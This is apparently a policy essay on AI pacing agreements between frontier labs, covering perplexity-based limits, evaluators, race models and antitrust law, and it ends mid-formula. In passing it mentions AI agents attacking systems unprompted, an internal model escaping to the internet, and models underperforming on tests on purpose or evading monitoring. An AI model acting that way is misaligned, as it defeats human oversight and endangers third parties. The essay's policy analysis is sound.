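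In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. AI was already speeding up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's call the same day, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had made a similar appeal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

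In September, Chris Lehane confirmed private safety talks between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but the talks never led to any published terms, limits or timetable. On 30 November, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, so the talks had probably not produced a common standard by then.

### A quantity to limit

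OpenAI wants to limit how intelligent models become, judging their intelligence by how well they predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Eight days later, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers limit how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model.

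The yardstick is perplexity. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a test text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so on average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For n tokens,

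perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. A perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69.

Pachocki puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, at a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 over the whole period. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. This uncertainty is the best argument for using loss as the measure, because developers can test only for dangers they have thought of, while a limit on loss would apply before anyone knew what to test for.

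Developers that agree on a limit also need to use the same test. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which other companies don't normally have. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses a case in which Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, ran the test on its MAI-2 base model and reported a loss of 0.819. The two companies' numbers are comparable because they also split text into tokens in the same way, which most developers don't.

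Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and doesn't measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index.

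| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differ in capability, scoring 130, 133 and 140, despite having almost the same loss.

Pachocki had already conceded this weakness, and OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, so the companies are closer on this point than they may appear. Kaplan's other objections are harder to answer. A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, escaping the limit while giving up almost nothing, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains. For example, it might leave text resembling the test out of pretraining and teach the same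 skills later. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to misalign models. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan would add three measurements: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability score would have caught o3. But a model can do badly on a test on purpose, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them. More measurements make cheating harder, but someone still needs to inspect the training.

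Computing power is easier to count, but a cap on it may miss the models that matter. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a cap at that level would not have restricted them.

Developers could instead limit the risk itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours setting a maximum level of risk, judged by outside assessors, for example less than 1 percent existential risk per month. At exactly 1 percent a month, the risk over a year would be about 11 percent, so even this limit would allow a great deal of danger. The assessors would also have to estimate a probability that experts disagree about enormously. The group admits that its plan needs more preparation than the others and may be difficult to carry out well.

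OpenAI and Anthropic had not settled on a number by early December. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026), citing Reuters, noted that Pachocki had not specified the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. He had suggested one example of a milestone, a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

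### Seeing what a rival is doing

Amodei's proposals are strongest on observation. In September he asked every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators continuous access, much like employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI followed.

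*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a US law that would make such evaluators compulsory. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human oversight. Infobae reported that the plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to improve the next one. The wait would apply to internal models that advance the frontier, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

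A rival cannot check this by watching product releases. Anthropic's curve includes unreleased internal models from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. On 4 December, the August model was still unreleased after more than 90 days. If Anthropic had skipped the whole waiting period for that model, a rival that saw only releases would not have known. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this detection lag can make pacing collapse.

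Evaluators inside the company could shorten the lag, but they would need extensive access. AI Futures Project points out that auditors must be able to tell when a company is using AI to automate AI research. This is difficult because the same model may write code for both a customer's website and the next training run. The evaluators must also be free to tell rivals that a company has broken a limit, without revealing how its models work. If they can report only to the company they inspect, rivals cannot act on their findings.

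Evaluators have had less access than was promised. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have let them in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Zvi also doubts that compulsory risk reports would be hard to game. Anthropic already has one safety framework for a California law and another for its own use.

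Publishing loss curves is an easier kind of openness, and OpenAI did it even though the figures were commercially sensitive. OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves use different data and units, so only their shapes are comparable. The curves are therefore unsuitable for enforcing a common limit, but they also don't show either company exactly how far ahead or behind it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing this can make a decisive race between close rivals more dangerous.

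### What happens after a breach

OpenAI named no penalty for a developer that crosses a limit. In the game-theoretic models, the usual penalty is that everyone goes back to racing. But that brings back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent, and people outside the companies would share that danger even though they had nothing to do with the breach.

A response in proportion to the breach would do less damage than permanent punishment. Suppose two developers have agreed to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, and one starts on the first day. If the evaluators report this within a week, the other may start too, so the cheat's head start is about a week instead of 90 days. Both can then wait again with their next models. This works only if the other developer has a comparable model ready, and it requires the developers to be more patient than permanent punishment does.

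A legal penalty would be better still, because it would punish only the developer that cheated while the others kept pacing. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei thinks only a law can secure widespread compliance, and he wants regulators to be able to ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. A private contract could also include penalties, but antitrust law may forbid a contract that limits what rivals sell. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

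So far, the companies have held back only unilaterally. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after a fault in the network filters let an internal model get onto the internet during training. It resumed training 11 days later. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, though no incident had forced it to. Because these pauses delayed the companies' own work, they are better evidence of intent than a speech, and they may make a rival more willing to risk cooperating.

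But neither company made its pause depend on what the other did, so neither gave the other a new reason to be careful. Anthropic also continued smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time. Zvi notes that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A rival deciding how much to trust Anthropic would want a firmer promise.

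### A reason for the leader to join

A cap on capability affects the leader first. Under a limit of 0.70 on the same test, a developer at 0.72 could gain almost nothing more from pretraining, while Microsoft at 0.819 could keep improving for some time. An equal waiting period for all developers would preserve their order, but one for frontier models only would again slow the leader most. Leaders may accept being slowed because they fear a disaster or expect regulation anyway. Slowing down together also saves money, which matters to OpenAI. Infobae put four of OpenAI's computing contracts at about $710 billion, or 14 times the company's yearly revenue at the current rate.

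If those reasons are not enough, the others could pay the leader to wait, or the leader could pay a laggard not to race. Side payments are simple and work even when the companies disagree about who will win. But a developer paid up front can take the money and race anyway, and payments in instalments unravel, as in Stafford and Trager's model. Payments for restraint may also attract new developers who threaten to race just to get paid.

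Alternatively, all developers could promise that whoever wins will share the profits. The losers then benefit only if the winner's AI arrives safely, and each developer has less to gain by rushing. But the leader gives up the most. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of beating its only rival, and the winner must give the loser a fifth of the prize. The leader's expected share falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the chance of a safe arrival was 80 percent without sharing, sharing must raise it to about 94 percent for the leader to break even, ignoring what else it would lose in a disaster. The promise is also hardest to enforce after a decisive win, when it matters most, because the winner may be too powerful to sue.

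### An intermediary that makes cooperation pay

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a different incentive, which benefits developers before anyone deploys. An intermediary arranges voluntary deals in which developers share computing power, data or design ideas. It charges a fee on each deal and spends the money on safety research. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued for taxing activities that harm other people.

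Kapelko builds on a 2025 model of the race by Tan. Finished AI has a value V and costs I to build. It is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe, both sides lose D. The follower receives a share S of the value, and the leader receives the rest. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A developer would rather lead than follow when V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). D does not appear in this condition because a disaster hurts both developers equally, whoever builds the AI. But the leader has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). If this second threshold is higher than the first, developers race when V is between the two, even though the winner expects a loss. The paper calls this range the Suicide Region.

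If I = 1, D = 20, S = 0.2 and π = 0.8, the region runs from about V = 2.1 to V = 7.8. At V = 4, the leader can expect −2.4 and the follower −3.4, while both would get 0 if neither built. Sharing the winner's profits can close the region by itself, but the follower's share would have to rise from 20 to about 44 percent. The matchmaker tries to close it by making the AI safer, but with S still at 0.2, π would have to reach about 98 percent.

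A deal multiplies the two developers' combined value, V₁ + V₂, by k, so together they gain (k − 1)(V₁ + V₂), which they split equally. They use the matchmaker if its fee is lower than both this gain and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. That cost includes finding out what each has that the other needs, agreeing on ownership and checking compliance.

The deal itself does harm, because developers whose AI becomes valuable sooner will deploy it sooner. Kapelko assumes that π = 1 − e^(−λT), where T is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research progresses. The fee f should equal the expected damage from the lost time:

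f = λe^(−λT) × 2(k − 1)/μ × D.

Here μ is the rate at which the value of AI grows. The first factor is the safety lost per unit of time, and 2(k − 1)/μ is the total time the two developers lose. The fees then pay for research that raises λ and therefore π. For a fixed T, λ would have to be about two and a half times as high to eliminate the region in the example.

Kapelko expects the gain from a deal to exceed any reasonable fee easily, but the formulas give reason for doubt. If the two developers have the same V, the factor 2(k − 1) appears in both the gain and the fee and cancels out. They will pay the full fee only if

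V > λe^(−λT)D/μ.

If safety research lasts two years and the value of AI grows by 50 percent a year, the right-hand side is about 6.4 in the example. At V = 4, even an excellent deal would not be worth the fee, so the matchmaker would collect nothing. A fee low enough to attract the developers would not cover the damage. The scheme therefore works least well when a disaster would be very damaging and the world most needs it.

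Developers might also use the matchmaker once and then deal directly to avoid the fee. Kapelko proposes excluding anyone who does this from later deals. If each developer gains 3 from a deal, pays 1 as its half of the fee and expects one deal per round, the threat works when the discount factor δ is above one third, provided the matchmaker finds out about the direct deals.

The main assumption is that the safety research the intermediary pays for does not speed up capabilities. Kapelko shows that if too much of this research also advances capabilities, the intermediary accelerates the race, and arranging more deals will not fix this. Finding research that clearly meets this condition may be hard, since advances in areas such as reasoning improve both safety and capabilities.

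### Developers outside the agreement

Any developer that stays out of an agreement to slow down can use the time to catch up. A national law could bind domestic companies that refuse to sign, but not companies in other countries. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over developers in authoritarian states, above all China.

This condition limits the total delay to the length of the lead, however the companies spread it out. Suppose American companies lead by six months and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead then lasts 12 months, during which the Americans make six months' progress. At three-quarters speed it lasts 24 months, but they still end up six months behind where they would have been. In September, Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*,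 describes Chinese models as months behind on general benchmarks, so the lead alone would probably not provide that much time.

Amodei therefore also wants to slow China down through controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against copying models by distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Qian thinks this could undermine pacing. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer, and the policies suggest that a larger lead is always better. One way to widen the lead is to speed up American AI development, including by recursive self-improvement, which is what pacing is supposed to prevent.

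Qian attributes much of the worry to anxiety, since evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, and is less worried that China would push the frontier much further by itself. These views have some merit, because the six-month calculation assumes that outsiders keep their pace when the leaders slow down, but outsiders who learn partly by copying the leaders' models would have less to copy. However, this helps only while they are behind, and a government determined to win could spend more on its own research.

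The governments showed little interest in September. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei has since welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could let the two countries warn each other about accidents, but it would not let them inspect each other's unreleased models.

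## When cooperation among developers harms everyone else

Companies that slow down together bring less to market, or bring it later. So do the members of a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit supply or keep prices up so that customers pay more. A cartel member keeps to its quota because it expects a price war if it cheats, which is the logic of grim trigger. Anything that would make a pacing agreement last, such as a measurable limit, inspections and a penalty, would do the same for a cartel.

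A slowdown can be profitable for AI developers because each new model makes the previous one harder to sell at full price. If nobody launches a model for six months, every developer can keep charging for its current models and delay the expense of training new ones.

### A delay that pays the firms either way

As an illustration, suppose the leading developers agree to a joint delay that earns them 20 in total but leaves their customers 50 worse off, through higher prices and a longer wait for better models. Society then loses 30, so the delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 30 in expected harm. Suppose also that a disaster would cause 40,000 in damage, nearly all of it to people outside the companies.

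| Fall in the probability of disaster | Expected harm avoided | Firms' gain | Customers' loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 40 | 20 | 50 | +10 |
| 0.05 percentage points | 20 | 20 | 50 | −10 |

The break-even point is 0.075 percentage points. The firms gain 20 on either side of it, so their willingness to delay does not show anything about safety. Even if they bore 1 percent of the damage, they would gain 20.4 from the useful delay and 20.2 from the useless one.

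Their willingness would mean more if the delay cost them money, as the pauses OpenAI and Anthropic each made alone in autumn 2026 probably did.

A regulator could in principle work out the net effect and approve only the first delay, but nobody can distinguish a fall of 0.1 points from one of 0.05 when well-informed people's estimates of the probability of disaster differ by a factor of ten or more. American antitrust law largely avoids this calculation.

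### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement "per se", without asking why the companies made them or what effect they had. These are mainly agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

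The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases, and the department can also bring criminal cases. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines how these rules might apply to AI developers. The last four rows of the table come from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under that scheme, when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models.

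| What the developers do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models or report accidents to each other | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
| Share safety methods | Rule of reason, riskier if they also reveal prices or release dates |
| Write common safety standards | Usually rule of reason |
| Agree on a minimum price for their safest models | Condemned outright |
| Leave business customers to one firm and consumers to another | Condemned outright |
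| Pause, each by its own decision | Little risk, since there is no agreement |
| Sign a contract to pause together | Serious risk of outright condemnation |
| Hire the same auditor, whose findings make all of them pause | Uncertain, with a case for the rule of reason |
| Pause because a statute requires it | Lawful |

The list includes a price floor because developers might want one for a respectable reason, such as protecting their safety budgets from a price war, though courts would not consider that reason.

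Developers with a common auditor could cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about televised college football. The Supreme Court declined to condemn the colleges' agreement outright because teams must agree on some rules to have a game to sell. The analogy is rather weak, since AI companies can build and sell models without agreeing on when to stop.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court that followed the same reasoning in the worked example would count the customers' loss of 50 and ignore the 40 of avoided harm.

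*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not party to any sale. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Felstead also points out that a plaintiff would prove an agreement exists by using the same commitments, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause effective.

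### Protection that already exists

Congress has already relaxed these rules for some research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government are liable only for actual losses. The act probably covers joint work on tests and benchmarks. But it applies only to companies carrying out a contract, so it would not protect informal favours like those between von Hippel's steel engineers. It also excludes agreements that restrict what the members sell, so it does not cover most pauses. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also describes the protection for pacing as partial.

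Felstead suggests amending the act to allow a pause in response to a specific danger, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. A second model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information and providing assistance to address risks from frontier models. It would let the government seek a court order to stop anticompetitive conduct.

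Antitrust agencies can offer reassurance without waiting for Congress. Under guidelines they withdrew in December 2024, the department and the FTC presumed some collaborations lawful, including those whose members held no more than 20 percent of the market. Research ventures also qualified if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. The largest AI developers would struggle to meet either condition. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. A company can also ask the department for a business review letter, which explains how the department would probably respond to a particular plan.

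Legal concerns may already be limiting cooperation. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests them as a possible reason why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. Commercial secrecy explains that choice at least as well.

### The same acts under European law

European Union law also distinguishes agreements that have the object of restricting competition from those that only have that effect, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits both. An agreement to limit output normally restricts competition by object, even if the parties have good intentions. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Irish beef processors had restricted competition by object when they planned to pay some of them to leave an industry with too many plants, although they said they were trying to rescue the industry.

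In the EU, unlike in the United States, companies may defend even an agreement of this kind if they can show that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Companies could defend a pause to prevent a disaster on those terms, since their customers would be among the people it protected. They would have to prove the benefit, though, which again raises the problem of measuring a very small change in probability.

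EU law is more lenient toward joint research. Felstead quotes a 2023 regulation that exempts many research agreements from the prohibition because companies with complementary skills are likely to make more progress together. Competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, and an agreement that limits output normally loses the exemption. The largest developers would therefore often have to defend joint testing without the exemption, though that should be much easier than defending a pause.

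Safety cooperation can do harm even when it causes no delay, if companies agree not to outdo each other. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, in technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it reported the arrangement.

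AI developers that wrote a common safety standard could end up doing the same, with no one doing more than the minimum. This would undermine what Amodei calls the race to the top. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. That pressure disappears if every company has promised to do the same thing.

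### The argument over an exemption

American officials were watching cooperation between AI developers months before Amodei called for pacing. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his staff discussed information sharing and collaboration in the industry every day, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

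The argument became public in September, when Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" in his first essay on pacing. The case for a waiver is that companies must talk to find out which safety measures they could all accept, and a cautious lawyer may prevent those talks. The public then loses the benefit of cooperation that a court would have allowed.

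The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver to continue the companies' existing safety talks. He compared the talks to airlines helping each other with safety, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The comparison supports sharing safety information, since airlines that share the cause of a near miss still compete over routes and fares, but it does not support an agreement to fly fewer planes.

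That difference explains much of the dispute. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary, likens warnings about vulnerabilities and attacks to the cybersecurity exchanges that the agencies approved in a 2014 policy statement. It considers agreements on release dates, training investment and the pace of development much closer to violating antitrust law. Lehane and Amodei can therefore both be right, he about conversations and Amodei about a coordinated slowdown needing more legal cover.

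FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be suspicious when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. New competitors can undercut a cartel if they are free to enter the market, and established firms may still compete with each other when regulation keeps newcomers out. Combining a regulatory barrier with an exemption is worse for customers than either alone because it removes both protections. Ferguson does not oppose all guidance on collaboration, though, since he had objected to withdrawing the old guidelines.

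Two former antitrust enforcers, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption. Kanter argued that AI companies don't have to coordinate to make safe products. This is true of faults that a company can fix in its own model, but it is less convincing when the fix takes months and a less careful rival can use that time to get ahead. The pacing proposals are about that second case.

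Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, offered to meet any developer with a concern and said the department might update its 2014 statement. No developer had asked him for a meeting by 17 September, which made the legal obstacle look less urgent than the companies had suggested, although Amodei's essay was only a few days old. By 7 October, companies had made a much larger request than permission for some conversations. They had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

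Most antitrust specialists seem to prefer agency guidance to a legislative exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of experts about a joint slowdown. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, and several wanted the agencies to issue guidance or answer companies' requests promptly. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that accepting safety as a justification would let companies invoke every other social goal too.

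Guidance tells companies what the agencies intend to do. Unlike an exemption, it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and a new administration can withdraw it. Guidance may be enough for joint testing, which is probably lawful anyway, but it would give much less reassurance to a company considering a pause.

### The Banks–Schiff proposal

Congress had considered a narrower exemption before Amodei's essay appeared. The effort, associated with the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, used the defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had got the exemption into the bill earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the September headline suggests that the exemption was later removed.

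The bill was still before Congress in late November, when members of both parties were pressing to add limits on chip exports, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Negotiators could in principle restore the exemption. If they don't, its supporters will have to persuade a new Congress in which Democrats control both chambers. Incoming committee chairs have promised more oversight of technology companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

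### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that rules for such an important technology should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". He saw Amodei's plan as one of several attempts by established Silicon Valley companies to shape regulation in their favour.

Economists call this regulatory capture. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. A large developer could gain from expensive testing requirements even if it sincerely believed in every test. If evaluations and risk reports cost $50 million a year, they take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a developer that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million.

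The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that models that anyone can download may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic. Rules that hold developers responsible for how people use their models would heavily burden competitors that release such models, because they cannot take a model back after releasing it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he proposed slowing it. But how much a leader gains depends on the rule, because heavy compliance costs keep newcomers away, while a cap on capability restrains the leader first.

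Legislators can also write rules that spare small companies. California's law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a threshold protects a start-up only until it grows large enough to challenge the leaders. Gomez also has commercial interests, since Cohere competes with Anthropic for business customers. Neither side's motives determine whether a rule prevents enough harm to justify its burdens.

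Amodei's later proposal for a law would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. It would also give elected officials the final say. But the risk of regulatory capture would remain, since American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals. A new regulator could also cause delays. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, warned that models would wait in long queues for approval while China imposed no such constraint, according to Fortune (2026).

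### Safeguards against a safety cartel

Limiting what the companies may discuss protects customers from higher prices. The 2014 statement on cybersecurity took this approach, covering technical information about threats rather than prices, costs or business plans. In the worked example, developers allowed to discuss only tests and the conditions for a pause could still undercut each other on existing models. Customers would lose less than 50. The firms would gain less than 20, so their willingness to delay would be somewhat better evidence of concern about safety. A pacing agreement requires some discussion of timing, so it needs the other safeguards more than joint testing does.

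Opening membership to any developer that meets published conditions helps protect smaller rivals, because the founders cannot keep warnings to themselves or write a standard that only their own models pass. But it doesn't protect customers, because a cartel that includes every seller is stronger than one that leaves some out. More members also means more chances for dangerous information to leak, so it may be better to announce a finding widely but share its details only with companies that need them to fix their models.

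Government observers can catch side deals on prices or customers, and they can ask for evidence when companies say a danger requires a delay. They need to be independent of the companies. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and a contract of that size gives Accenture a strong reason not to upset its client. Officials don't have this conflict, but they may have others, such as wanting domestic companies to stay ahead of China.

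Publishing results guards against the useless delay in the second row of the worked example. If companies have to report what they tested, found and changed, outsiders can judge whether the delay made the systems any safer and see when a common standard has stopped improving. The reports should cover completed safety work but not future release dates, because competitors can use each other's announced plans to coordinate without meeting.

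Felstead's time limit also protects customers if the companies have overestimated the danger. The pause expires unless the companies can justify extending it, so customers face one mistaken delay rather than an open-ended series of them.

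## Giving up the race to help a rival finish

A developer that stops competing altogether and puts its researchers and computers to work for a rival gives up far more than one that joins a pause and can go back to work when the pause expires. In 2018 OpenAI promised to help a rival in this way under certain circumstances. It has not yet done so, and its recent statements cast doubt on whether it would.

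### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival and help it instead in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles first published in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI limited the promise to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The company left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone.

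Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company's commercial arm originally had a contractual duty to put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of profit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, without mentioning the Charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware demanded changes before letting the plan go ahead in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Delaware News (2025) lists a similar condition.

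These conditions preserved the promise but did not make it enforceable. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed them as a fresh commitment to stop and assist, but noted that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes, such as a new mission, but rewriting the Charter is not one of them.

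In March 2026, critics argued that a rival had already met the trigger. The timing was at least arguable, since Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Sam Altman as saying that AGI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. But the trigger depends on a single project's chances. If AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving within two years, and two developers are equally likely to build it first, each has only a 40 percent chance of being first. OpenAI never specified whether "success" means being first or just finishing within two years. If finishing is enough, both might qualify.

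A month later, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* but did not promise to assist anyone. He expected that OpenAI would at times work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which sounds more like a joint pause than stepping aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, because the Charter page still included the promise in August. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the promise and to describe how it had prepared to carry it out.

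On 30 November, OpenAI said it believed in an ecosystem where many companies can succeed, not a race with a single winner. If several companies are going to succeed, OpenAI has no obvious rival to step aside for, so its promise could stop having any practical effect even if OpenAI never withdrew it.

### When stepping aside is rational

Suppose a developer values its own safe win at V and loses D in a disaster. If its rival wins safely, it still receives a share θ of V by its own lights, because it cares how AI turns out or expects to benefit from the rival's success. This share is the value overlap. If the developer competes, it wins with probability w, and the probability of disaster is q₁. If it assists, the rival wins for certain unless there is a disaster, which has probability q₂. The two choices are worth

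competing: (1 − q₁)[wV + (1 − w)θV] − q₁D

assisting: (1 − q₂)θV − q₂D.

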